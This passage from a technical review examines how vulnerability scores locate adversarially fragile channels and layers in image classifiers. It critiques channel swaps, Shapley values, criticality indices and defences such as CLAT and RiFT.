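Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks, C&W and HopSkipJump, the latter of which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. Against the whole network, both were almost as successful as Auto-PGD, reducing accuracy to 0.37% and 1.86% respectively. But swapping three channels now reduced accuracy only slightly, and large drops appeared only when nearly all 16 channels were adversarial.

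The sets of channels nevertheless ranked in almost the same order by their effect on the logits under all three attacks. Sets that changed the logits a lot under Auto-PGD also tended to have relatively large effects under the other two attacks, though smaller than under Auto-PGD.

Coppola and Lee conclude that the other attacks spread their perturbation over more channels. A simpler explanation is that C&W and HopSkipJump look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while Auto-PGD uses its full budget to raise the loss as far as it can. Restoring even a few channels to their clean values returns an input to the correct side if it has only just crossed the boundary between two classes, but not if it is far beyond the boundary. Shrinking each Auto-PGD perturbation until it barely succeeds and repeating the swaps would show how much of the difference remains.

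The rankings may also agree for reasons largely unrelated to attacks. All three measurements use the same filters and the same later layers, so a channel that strongly influences the logits might rank high for any disturbance. Random noise of the same size would be a good control. If it gave the same ranking, the scores would mainly reflect how much the network depends on each channel.

### Does a large filter make a channel vulnerable?

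Channels with high scores tended to have filters with a large ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Coppola and Lee see this as a potential cause of vulnerability. At each position, the shift in a first-layer channel is the filter multiplied by the perturbation of the pixels beneath it. Its size is therefore at most

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂

where δ covers only those pixels. Doubling every weight doubles the shift.

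In a standard ResNet-20, however, the batch normalisation after the first convolution can absorb this factor, so the norm cannot be a cause by itself. A better candidate is the norm multiplied by the normalisation's learned scale and divided by the channel's standard deviation, which gives the filter's effective size after normalisation. This would still measure only how far a channel can move, not how strongly the logits respond.

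The correlation is also based on less data than the plots suggest. The plots include a separate point for each channel at each set size from 1 to 15, but the ResNet-20 layer has just 16 filters. Coppola and Lee say that the finding needs to be tested on more networks and datasets.

### Interactions between channels

If the effects of single channels on accuracy added up, no CIFAR-10 triple could lower accuracy by more than 3 × 19 = 57 points, but some lower it by over 90. As with the two blocks in the earlier swap example, several changes can together flip a label that none of them flips alone, even if their effects on the logits add up. The larger drops therefore don't necessarily mean that the channels interact inside the network.

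The logit distances allow a better test. If g_B were linear, the logit change for a triple would be the sum of the three single changes, and its length could not exceed the sum of their lengths. A triple with an AEL larger than the sum of its three single AELs would therefore prove that later layers combine the channels nonlinearly.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an AND gate as an analogy for parts that matter only together, and an OR gate for parts where any one is enough. The digit network resembles an AND gate with many inputs.

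Coppola and Lee's averages over larger sets can reveal such groups, but they also attribute some of the effect to channels that contribute nothing. In the next example, channels a and b each lower a lead of 1 logit by 0.6, and channel c does not change. The table shows the share of swaps that flip the label.

| Channel | Alone | Average over pairs containing it | All three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
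| a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three channels appear harmless when swapped one at a time, but c scores as high as the other two when all three are swapped together. In a larger layer, this problem starts before every channel is swapped. When k = 3 channels are swapped together, a channel whose activation never changes still gets a score equal to the average effect of swapping every possible pair of the other channels.

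The Shapley value in the last column comes from game theory and corrects for this. It adds the channels one at a time in every possible order, and credits each with the change that its arrival makes:

φ(j) = average over orders of [ V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S) ]

Here S is the set of channels added before j, and V is the effect being measured. The values add up to the effect of swapping all channels. In the example, the label flips when the second of a and b is added, so each gets credit in half of the orders. For the two networks with 16 channels, Coppola and Lee have already measured every set of channels, so computing exact Shapley values would require no further passes through either network.

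Shapley values can only be estimated for larger networks. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated them for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by sampling random orders of the filters and concentrating on those that might belong to the top 100. It silenced a filter by replacing its output with its average over many images, rather than swapping in adversarial activations. It defined V as the success rate of a PGD attack minus clean accuracy, so a filter with a high Shapley value helps the attacker more than it helps ordinary classification.

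Silencing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the success rate of the original attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still fool the network. With the best competing score, which uses gradients, the same reduction required silencing 20 filters and lowered clean accuracy to 53.2%. In a separate test, Shapley values also worked better than filter norm for finding the filters that the network needs to recognise a particular class, such as zebras.

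Ghorbani and Zou found a rank correlation of only 0.3 between these scores and each filter's contribution to clean accuracy, and concluded that filters interact differently on adversarial images. Part of the difference arises because V subtracts clean accuracy, which lowers the score of any filter that clean accuracy depends on. Shapley values for attack success alone would give a fairer comparison.

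### Replacing logit distance with KL divergence

AEL uses the distance between logits, which includes changes that have no effect on the probabilities. One can replace it with the KL divergence between the clean output distribution p and the distribution p^Φ that the mixed activations produce:

D(Φ) = E [ KL( p ‖ p^Φ ) ], with p^Φ = softmax(g_B(h^Φ))

This needs no extra forward passes, because the logits are already available. Suppose the clean logits of a two-class network are 6 and 0, and three channels u, v and w change them as follows:

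| Swapped channels | Change in logits | Logit distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | +3, +3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| v | −1, +1 | 1.41 | 0.011 |
| w | −1, +1 | 1.41 | 0.011 |
| v and w | −2, +2 | 2.83 | 0.115 |
| all three | +1, +5 | 5.10 | 0.115 |

Logit distance ranks u first, although u cannot change any prediction. The KL divergence for u is zero. But the KL divergence for v and w together is more than five times the sum of their individual values, even though their effects on the logits add up exactly. A large KL divergence for a group of channels is therefore not evidence that they interact in the later layers, and the linearity test must still use the logits.

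Neither measure shows the direction of the change. A channel whose adversarial values make the network more confident in the correct class would raise both AEL and KL. Recording the change in the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes would separate helpful channels from harmful ones. Using JS divergence instead of KL would keep a few images from dominating the average.

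The choice of measure affects which parts of the network stand out. In experiments that swapped activations in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the effect of one word position stood out much more when measured by probability than by the difference between two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little time once the swap is done.

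### Substituting channels in the last layer

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar substitution at the other end of the network, in the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Pooling reduces each channel to a single number, and one set of weights turns these numbers into logits. The measure replaces a channel's clean value with its adversarial value and records the change in the class probabilities.

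At this depth the effect on each logit has a simple formula:

change in logit c = w_cj (a'_j − a_j)

where w_cj is the weight from channel j to class c. The effects of several channels on the logits therefore add up exactly, with none of the nonlinear interaction that the many layers after a first-layer swap can cause. Only the softmax makes the changes in probability unequal to their sum. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. For an image that the network classifies with near certainty, substituting any one of the 512 channels may barely change the probabilities, whereas the change in the logits would still show which channels matter.

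In practice, Li and colleagues multiplied each channel's activation by its weight for the correct class on clean images, and by its weight for the wrong class on adversarial images. They computed a confidence interval for each product and ranked channels by the gap between the two intervals. Because the products use different weights, this is not equivalent to ranking channels by the effect of substitution, although they treat it as such. For example, if a channel's activation is 1 on both inputs, and its weights are 2 for the correct class and −1 for the wrong one, the products are 2 and −1. The gap is 3, although substituting the channel changes nothing.

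The ranking still led to a plausible explanation of individual errors. When an attack made the network mistake planes for cars, channel 476, which normally responded to plane wheels, had the largest loss, and channel 214, which normally responded to car wheels, had the largest gain. When an attack made the network mistake cars for planes, channel 214 had the largest loss and channel 476 had the largest gain. The network still detected wheels in the image, but through the other class's channel.

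This ranking missed channel 403, which responded to the face in a clean picture of a cat and to the feet in the adversarial version, but had only a small gap. Li and colleagues found it with another measure, in which they replaced small patches of the clean image with adversarial pixels and looked for channels that responded where the patches mattered most.

Failing to flag channel 403 may be correct if the aim is to explain the output. The layers after the pooling receive only the channel's average, which does not show whether the activation was located on a face or on feet. If that average hardly changed, the channel's contribution to the logits hardly changed either. The small gap does not prove this, because two different weights are involved, but a direct substitution would settle it.

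### Mixed states that no image produces

A swapped network computes with a combination of activations that may never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states of two activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. The disc contains (r, 0) and (0, r), but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other can give (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

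Channel swaps in a first layer are an extreme case. Coppola and Lee's triples leave 13 of 16 channels at their clean values. On CIFAR-10 this fixes 13,312 activations, while an attacker can adjust only 3,072 input values. Unless the filters are highly redundant, any nonzero perturbation changes at least one of the 13 channels, so an attacker could not produce these mixed states through the input. The swaps show that the shift in three channels is enough to break the network, but not that an attacker could cause that shift without changing the other channels.

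Replacing one channel's clean activation with its adversarial value can put the network in a state that natural inputs don't produce. Such a state is harmless for many purposes if it differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. It is misleading if it activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are activations in two channels. On the clean input a is 1 and b is 0, and on the adversarial input a is 0 and b is 1, so the unit outputs 0 both times. Swapping only b makes both activations 1, and the unit outputs 1. Any effect it has on the logits would then count towards b's vulnerability score, although the unit contributed nothing to the actual attack.

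For small perturbations the risk is limited, because the mixed state always lies between the two real ones. Every activation has either its clean or its adversarial value, so

‖h^Φ − h‖² + ‖h^Φ − h'‖² = ‖h' − h‖²

The mixture is never further from the clean state than the adversarial state is. That distance is usually small in a first layer with a pixel budget of 8/255, but attacks move the activations much further in later layers, so mixtures there can be less natural.

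Grant and colleagues suggest checking which ReLUs are on. For channel swaps, one could count the later units that are active in the mixed run but in neither the clean nor the adversarial run. If the worst triples activate many more of these units than harmless triples do, part of their effect probably comes from the swap itself. One could also move the mixed state to the nearest point in the range of natural activations and check whether the effect remains. In an example Grant and colleagues worked out by hand, an intervention appeared to change the predicted class, but the change disappeared after this correction.

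## Which depths of a network score as fragile

Studies disagree on whether the most fragile layers are at the start, middle or end of a network. Panda reports the largest relative shifts in the middle of VGG-19, while the critical layers that Gopal and colleagues identify are spread throughout the network. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) attributes the vulnerability to early layers, because networks become robust only when those layers are trained on adversarial images. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) finds that clean and adversarial images separate mainly in late layers. For transformers, *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) finds that the most fragile depth differs for each pretraining method.

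| Score | Network | Data | Attack and budget | Most fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative shift | VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.05 | 4 to 10, with peaks at 5 and 7 |
| relative shift | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 0.05 | late |
| criticality index | six convolutional networks | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ten-step PGD, 0.03 | spread over the whole depth |
| robust accuracy after partial retraining | two VGGs, two ResNets | CIFAR-10, Imagenette | PGD, 8/255 | early |
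| robust accuracy after partial retraining | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | PGD, 4/255 | early and middle |
| overlap on a t-SNE map | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Auto-PGD, 8/255 | last third |
| reconstruction error | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | five attacks | a few layers, or only the logits |
| token similarity | ViT-Base | ImageNet pretraining | PGD against the layer itself, 10/255 | 1–3, 7–9 or 11–12 |
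| change in attribution | eight LLaMA-2 models | text classification | altered words | embedding layer |

Across the studies, activations tend to move further from their clean values in layers closer to the output, while changes to early layers, whether harmful or protective, tend to have the largest effect. The studies disagree on which layers amplify the shift most.

### Three rankings from one network

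Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone measured the same network under the same attack. Suppose an attack moves the input by 1% of its length, and four layers multiply the relative shift by 2, 2, 4 and 2. The last column shows the final shift if we instead leave the input clean and add a 1% shift right after each layer in turn.

| Layer | Amplification | Relative shift after the layer | Final shift after injection |
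|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 4 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 32% | 1% |

Layer 4 ranks highest by relative shift, layer 3 by amplification, and layer 1 by injection. The example assumes that layers stretch an injected shift as much as one that comes from the input, which is only roughly true of real networks.

Labiosa and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in their tests with typos. They mapped three sets of layers: those that moved most, those where a swap corrected the answer, and those where a small trained add-on could compensate for the damage. The three maps differed, and some were close to opposites.

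### Shifts usually grow towards the output

Valentim and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. They made a separate map for each layer and counted a clean image as overlapping with its adversarial version if it was closer to that version than to any clean image of another class. A layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap.

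In an undefended WideResNet-28-10, this share starts near 1 and falls most steeply in the last of the three groups of residual blocks. It is almost zero in every layer after that group's first block. Valentim and colleagues write in their abstract that differences emerge "early on", meaning before the final classification layer rather than near the input. They also cite a 2022 study in which Cianfarani and colleagues used other similarity measures and likewise found high similarity in the early layers of undefended networks and almost none at the output.

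The decline is sometimes uneven. In a second network, designed by evolutionary search, the share dropped sharply at one convolution, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later and fell to zero near the end. Later layers may have shrunk the shift relative to the distance between classes, or the separate maps may have distorted it differently. The profile may also depend on how the network was trained, because Valentim and colleagues could not reproduce the WideResNet's results with networks they trained themselves.

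The score ignores any shift smaller than the distance to another class, so activations in the first layers can shift even when their score is near 1. Siddiqui and Breuel also drew t-SNE maps, but they plotted activations at single image positions instead of whole images. In a ResNet-50, clean and adversarial activations already differed substantially after the first of four blocks, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. The difference becomes visible at different depths in the two studies, but it grows with depth in both.

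The outputs of concept probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from one layer's activations, also change in later layers. When repeated FGSM steps make a classifier built on the CLIP image encoder mistake a lemon for a tomato, a probe for round shapes starts to respond at layer 11 but not at layers 0 or 6. This is weak evidence that the early layers are unaffected, because the probes have trouble detecting round shapes there even in clean images.

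Panda's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 fit the same pattern. The paper doesn't list each layer's relative shift, but we can estimate it from the layer's final precision, since each layer starts at 16 bits and loses 16 times its relative shift. The first three layers kept 9, 8 and 7 bits, which implies relative shifts of about 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56. From the twelfth layer on, every layer kept only 2 bits, which implies a relative shift of about 0.88.

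### The middle peak in VGG-19

VGG-19 is the exception in Panda's results, but less so than the description of its high-scoring layers as "middle" suggests, because they are all in the first half of the network. Panda's layer numbers include pooling steps. In the standard VGG-19, layers 5 and 7 are the fourth and fifth of 16 convolutions, and the high-scoring range from layer 4 to layer 10 covers convolutions 3 to 8.

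The assigned precision also implies a second peak near the output. In that list, which leaves out pooling layers, the implied scores are between 0.69 and 0.88 for layers 2 to 9, between 0.44 and 0.50 for layers 11 to 13, and between 0.81 and 0.88 for the last three. These values come from a network about 30 epochs into training, so they may not match the plotted profile exactly, but they show that a high relative shift can shrink and grow again within one network.

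Panda's ablation test, which set random units to zero, can't distinguish fragile layers from merely important ones because Panda doesn't report accuracy on clean inputs. The steep drop in accuracy at layers 5 and 7 is also odd evidence of fragility, because removing units that carry an attack should weaken the attack, as silencing 16 filters did in *Neuron Shapley*.

The results for the two low-scoring layers are hard to explain. In the standard CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19, layers 15 and 17 have 8,192 and 2,048 activations. Removing 99.99% of them would leave an average of 0.8 and 0.2 activations. If a layer had none left, the network would give the same output for every image and classify 10% of the test set correctly, yet Panda reports about 31% and 28%. The removal probably worked differently from how the paper describes it.

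### Changes to early layers have the largest effect

Siddiqui and Breuel divided each network into six modules and trained it on either clean or adversarial images. They chose a cut-off, reset all modules on one side of it, and retrained only those modules on the other kind of image. Whichever kind they started with, the final network was robust only if its early modules had been trained on adversarial images. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

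They also tried every combination of modules in a ResNet-18 to see whether some mixture of early and late modules worked better, but the early ones remained essential. When they moved the cut-off one layer at a time, retraining the first layer brought the largest gain, though no single layer accounted for most of the improvement. The gains levelled off after about seven layers. In the MNIST filtering experiment described earlier, most of the damage to an ordinary network was similarly in the first two convolutions.

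On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered too. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the first modules contain too few of the network's parameters to make it robust on such a large dataset. But they also halved the perturbation budget for ImageNet and trained with a single-step attack instead of seven-step PGD, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

They conclude that vulnerability arises mainly in the early layers, though the experiment shows more directly where adversarial training works. In the four-layer example, halving any layer's amplification would halve the final shift, so amplification alone cannot explain why early layers matter more. A likelier reason is that later layers cannot recover information that early layers lose. If a frozen early layer gives nearly the same activations for an adversarial cat as for a clean dog, retraining the later layers will not let them tell the two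 apart. Retrained early layers, however, can remove a perturbation before it reaches the frozen layers after them.

Siddiqui and Breuel found that resetting a single early layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, without retraining, tended to raise robust accuracy. This evidence is weaker because resetting a layer usually also lowers clean accuracy, so part of the apparent robustness may be guessing. A network that ignored its input would classify 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack, while an intact undefended network would classify nearly 0% correctly.

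Random noise in a language model has a similar effect. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) applied noise to one layer at a time in a 40-layer model that names pictures. Mean accuracy was 20.2% with noise at the first layer and 71.9% at the last. At the early layers, even fairly weak noise made the model produce invented words or no answer. The noise was not adversarial, and as with any injection, the result depends on every layer the noise passes through, not only the first.

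### Where the shift grows fastest

The criticality index should be better at locating a layer's own contribution, since it divides each layer's shift by the previous layer's. Gopal and colleagues published the five highest-scoring layers for six networks after 50 epochs of adversarial training:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Layers in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 39, 14, 1, 3, 88 | 39, 15, 1, 2, 91 | 2 |
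| WideResNet-70-16 | 4, 17, 1, 59, 62 | 3, 17, 2, 59, 61 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 34, 41, 48, 3, 36 | 34, 43, 45, 6, 32 | 1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 26, 1, 30, 3, 28 | 26, 2, 30, 3, 27 | 3 |
| VGG-19 | 9, 11, 5, 3, 1 | 8, 13, 5, 3, 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11, 10, 4, 2, 12 | 12, 9, 5, 2, 13 | 2 |

Every network has critical layers both near the input and much deeper. Only one to three of the five layers selected in each network match exactly between the two datasets, although Gopal and colleagues call the selections near-identical. When the lists are compared rank by rank, 24 of the 30 pairs are the same layer or direct neighbours. This similarity is most impressive in the deep networks, where less overlap is expected by chance. Two random lists of five would share about 0.2 layers on average in DenseNet-121, but 1.4 in ResNet-18.

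Gopal and colleagues take the similarity as evidence that certain layers are inherently prone to learning fragile features. The formula may be another cause, because dividing by the number of activations raises the index wherever that number falls. In VGG-19, it falls at convolutions 3, 5, 9 and 13, the first after each pooling step. If the published numbers count convolutions, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists each include three of these four layers. Layer sizes are the same for both datasets, so this effect would make the lists similar even if the layers' real weaknesses differed. Recomputing the index with the square root of the number of activations would show how much of the pattern remains.

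Architecture probably also influences which layers score as fragile. *The Shape of Noise*, a 2026 study of corrupted images, reports that each architecture has its own pattern of layers that amplify or suppress a disturbance. Adversarial perturbations, unlike corruptions such as noise, target a network's weaknesses, so they could produce different patterns.

### Training can move the fragile layers

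The pretraining comparison holds the architecture fixed. Zheng, Ma and their co-authors used ViT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that represents each patch of an image as a token, a vector of 768 numbers. They optimised perturbations to make the clean and adversarial tokens at a chosen layer as dissimilar as possible, measured by their average cosine similarity. Similarity fell furthest at these layers:

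| Pretraining method | What the network learns from | Most fragile layers |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | reconstructing hidden parts of images | 1–3 |
| DINO | comparing altered versions of images, without labels | 7–9 |
| AugReg | labelled images | 11–12 |

This score uses a separate attack for each layer, unlike most scores in this section, so it comes closer to the worst case. Attacking all middle and late layers at once still gave a similar ranking of those layers.

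Cosine similarity could explain part of the difference because it stays high when clean and adversarial tokens share a large component, even if everything else changes. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but without the shared 10 it would be −1. The pretraining methods may produce shared components of different sizes. However, Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations that lowered the similarity more also fooled versions of the networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 more often, so the score reflects at least some real vulnerability.

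Adversarial training also changes the profile. In Siddiqui and Breuel's t-SNE maps of adversarially trained networks, clean and adversarial activations were much closer together in all four blocks, and even their densest regions matched, but attacks still succeeded on many images. They infer that these attacks turn one ordinary pattern of activations into another, rather than creating patterns that clean images never produce. If so, a measure based on unusual activations could miss a vulnerable layer.

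### The attack and its budget matter too

Yun and colleagues also used reconstruction errors to test their claim that attacks grow at only a few layers. They trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of a ResNet-110's earlier layers from those of its last hidden layer. The errors were fairly even across layers for clean images. Some attacks produced sharp peaks at a few layers, but PGD and Square Attack did not. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two mainly affect the logits.

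Yun and colleagues convert the errors into shares with a softmax, which makes the peaks look sharper than the errors are. With two layers, errors of 10 and 15 would become shares of 0.7% and 99.3%. A large error at a layer also doesn't show that the shift arose there. If an attack changed the activations abruptly at layer 60, those at layer 20 would still look clean, but reconstructing them from the last layer would fail.

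The apparent difference between attacks may partly come from their perturbation budgets. In the detection tests, FGSM had a budget of 0.05 and PGD had 0.02. When Yun and colleagues varied the budget from 0.01 to 0.1, larger perturbations became easier to detect from the intermediate layers and harder to detect from the logits. They interpret this as the attack moving from the logits into the hidden layers. A vulnerability profile measured at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

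### Language models under adversarial text

*Decomposed Trust* mainly studies compressed language models, but its layer analysis uses eight uncompressed LLaMA-2 models. It measures how much each layer type's influence on the loss changes between clean text and adversarial versions with altered words. In all eight models, the change averaged over three classification tasks is largest for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

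The paper says that the embedding layer is the most sensitive across all tasks, but its results show this in only 19 of the 24 combinations of model and task. A single task can also dominate the average. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the embedding layer scores 0.52 on a test of logical inference between sentences but 0.02 on each of the other two tasks. A feed-forward layer ranks second, behind the embedding layer, in every model. Next come the attention layers that compute keys and queries in the four larger models, and another feed-forward layer in the four smaller ones.

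This ranking compares types of layer, not depths. Each score combines all layers of one type, so a fragile attention layer counts the same near the input as near the output. The embedding layer's rank is also partly a result of the attack. Replacing a word replaces its whole embedding vector, which is a large change to the first layer. In attacks on image classifiers, the perturbation budget keeps the change to each pixel small.

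## Whether repairing high-scoring layers and channels improves robustness

If a score identifies the parts that make a network vulnerable, repairing those parts should raise robust accuracy more than giving other parts the same treatment. This comparison is needed because extra training, pruning or regularisation can help whichever parts receive it. A fair test repairs an equal number of low-scoring or randomly chosen parts in the same way, then runs a strong new attack on each repaired network. Few defences based on layer or channel scores come with such a test.

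### Retraining the layers with the highest criticality index

CLAT, the method of Gopal and colleagues, comes closest. It starts with 50 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. It then ranks the layers by criticality index, which is the shift after a layer divided by the shift before it. CLAT freezes all but the top few layers and trains those for another 50 epochs. It recomputes the ranking every ten epochs and may switch to other layers. It trains about 5% of the layers at a time, or five in DenseNet-121, three in ResNet-50 and one in ResNet-18.

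The weights θ_S of the selected layers S minimise this objective:

min over θ_S of E[ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ∈S ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂ ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalises how much the activations after each selected layer shift under an attack that targets those activations instead of the output. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

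This penalty omits the criticality index's denominator, which Gopal and colleagues drop because the shift before layer i doesn't depend on layer i's weights. That holds for a single layer, but if S also contains an earlier layer, training the earlier one changes the denominator. The penalty also depends on scale, so shrinking all of a layer's activations lowers it. The clean loss discourages this where the frozen later layers depend on the original scale, but not where batch normalisation restores it.

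The tests used ten-step PGD and AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.03. CLAT changes only the network's weights, so AutoAttack needs no adaptation. On CIFAR-10, CLAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 to 3.3 points in six networks, compared with adversarial training for all 100 epochs. Clean accuracy also rose, for example from 81.38% to 83.78% in ResNet-50. In a WideResNet-70-16 that was already much more robust, CLAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 72.34%.

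### What the controls show

For three networks, Gopal and colleagues gave other layers the same treatment. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Layers that CLAT trains | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (adversarial training throughout) | 47.56% | 46.22% | 40.48% |
| highest index | 49.91% | 49.45% | 42.86% |
| lowest index | 48.81% | 47.10% | 40.91% |
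| random | 39.81% | 40.29% | 33.50% |
| first selection, never updated | 47.12% | 46.08% | – |

Training the highest-scoring layers gave the best result in every network. It beat training the lowest-scoring layers by 1.1 points in DenseNet-121, 2.4 in ResNet-50 and 2.0 in ResNet-18, and these margins are the best estimate of how much the ranking contributes. Training the lowest-scoring layers also beat the baseline, so the rest of the gain doesn't depend on choosing critical layers. In DenseNet-121, this remainder is more than half of the improvement.

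Training random layers did 6.8 to 9.0 points worse than training the lowest-scoring ones, which is hard to explain. If the benefit grew steadily with the index, random layers should land between the highest and the lowest. Layers with middling scores may respond badly to this training, or the random runs may have gone wrong for another reason. Training random layers also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 79.01%, whereas training the lowest-scoring layers raised it to 82.30%. Gopal and colleagues picked the best number of layers for the highest- and lowest-scoring runs, but mention no such search for the random ones. The nine-point gap between the highest-scoring and random layers in ResNet-50 therefore probably overstates the value of the index.

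CLAT lost its entire benefit when it kept training only the layers it selected first. Gopal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in those layers. Updating the selection also spreads training over more of the network. In ResNet-50, three successive selections covered seven different layers. Wider coverage can't fully explain the benefit, because the runs with randomly selected layers also changed layers during training and did far worse.

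Part of CLAT's advantage comes from avoiding overfitting in the network as a whole. Under plain adversarial training, robust accuracy levelled off and then declined, while under CLAT it kept rising. CLAT also beat a baseline that avoids the decline by stopping early, as long as CLAT trained no more than 10% of the layers. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and report the lowest robust accuracy but not the spread, so differences of about a percentage point are hard to judge.

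In ResNet-18, LoRA matched CLAT's robustness without using a criticality score. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, had 55.38% accuracy under PGD, and CLAT had 55.37%. CLAT had higher clean accuracy, at 83.89% compared with 76.57% for LoRA.

Some of the published figures also conflict. In the comparison with random layers on CIFAR-100, the row for ResNet-18's critical layers has the same three figures as VGG-19 in the main results. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, CLAT's accuracy under PGD is 33.23% in one table and 44.12% in another, with the same clean accuracy. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 has 40.12% accuracy under FAB alone but 51.50% under AutoAttack, which includes FAB. That is possible only if the separate FAB test used a larger budget or a different norm. None of these conflicts involves the ResNet-50 results in the table, but they make independent replication more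 valuable.

### Retraining the least critical layer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, recommend what looks like the opposite. Their method, RiFT, retrains the layer that matters least to robustness. They measure this by module robust criticality (MRC), the largest rise in adversarial loss that a limited change to one layer's weights can cause:

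MRCᵢ = max over ‖Δθᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖ of [ R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ) ]

Here θᵢ denotes the weights of layer i, and R is the loss on adversarial inputs. The limit is a tenth of the norm of the layer's weights, so rescaling a layer doesn't change this score, though it can change the criticality index.

In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the scores varied widely between layers. The worst change to the least critical layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 12.94 and 53.0 points for the most critical layer, which lost the network almost all its robust accuracy.

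RiFT freezes everything except the least critical layer and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs. It then mixes the old and new weights:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

It keeps the mixture with the highest clean accuracy among those that lose at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9. In ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, and accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions rose from 73.56% to 75.69%. Robust accuracy, measured only with ten-step PGD, barely changed, from 53.63% to 53.65%. On each of three datasets, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 to 2.0 points across three networks.

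Zhu and colleagues also trained other parts of the ResNet-18:

| Part trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| all layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |

The last four rows each lost about a point of robust accuracy, which the rule for choosing α would not have allowed, so the table compares one network that had to meet the rule with four that did not. It is fairer to compare the full curve of mixtures for each part. On CIFAR-10, the least critical layer gave the best trade-off in that comparison too, and the most critical layer gave the worst. On CIFAR-100, however, training the most critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy.

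In the last row, training the two least critical layers together reduced robustness as much as training the single most critical one. Changing two layers together can be harmful even when changing either one alone is harmless, and MRC doesn't capture this because it changes one layer while holding the others fixed.

In theory, MRC guarantees that no weight change within the limit raises the adversarial loss by more than the score. In practice, Zhu and colleagues generate the adversarial inputs once, for the original weights, and keep them fixed as the weights change, so the computed score can underestimate the true maximum but not overestimate it. RiFT's training can also move the weights outside the permitted range, so the measured robustness of the final network matters more than the guarantee.

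### Why both methods can work

CLAT aims to improve robustness, whereas RiFT aims to improve clean accuracy. CLAT uses the criticality index, which measures how much a layer enlarges a shift in its input, and trains its chosen layers to reduce that shift. RiFT uses MRC, which measures how much robustness depends on a layer's current weights. It trains its chosen layer on clean images, so it needs one whose weights can change without reducing robustness.

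A layer could well have a high criticality index and a low MRC, and ResNet-18 may contain an example. RiFT's least critical layer in this architecture is the ninth or tenth convolution, depending on whether one counts the convolution on a shortcut, and the top two in CLAT's list are layers 11 and 10. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups trained their networks separately and may number layers differently. An experiment would settle how the scores are related if it computed both on one network and trained that network's high- and low-scoring layers with each of the two objectives.

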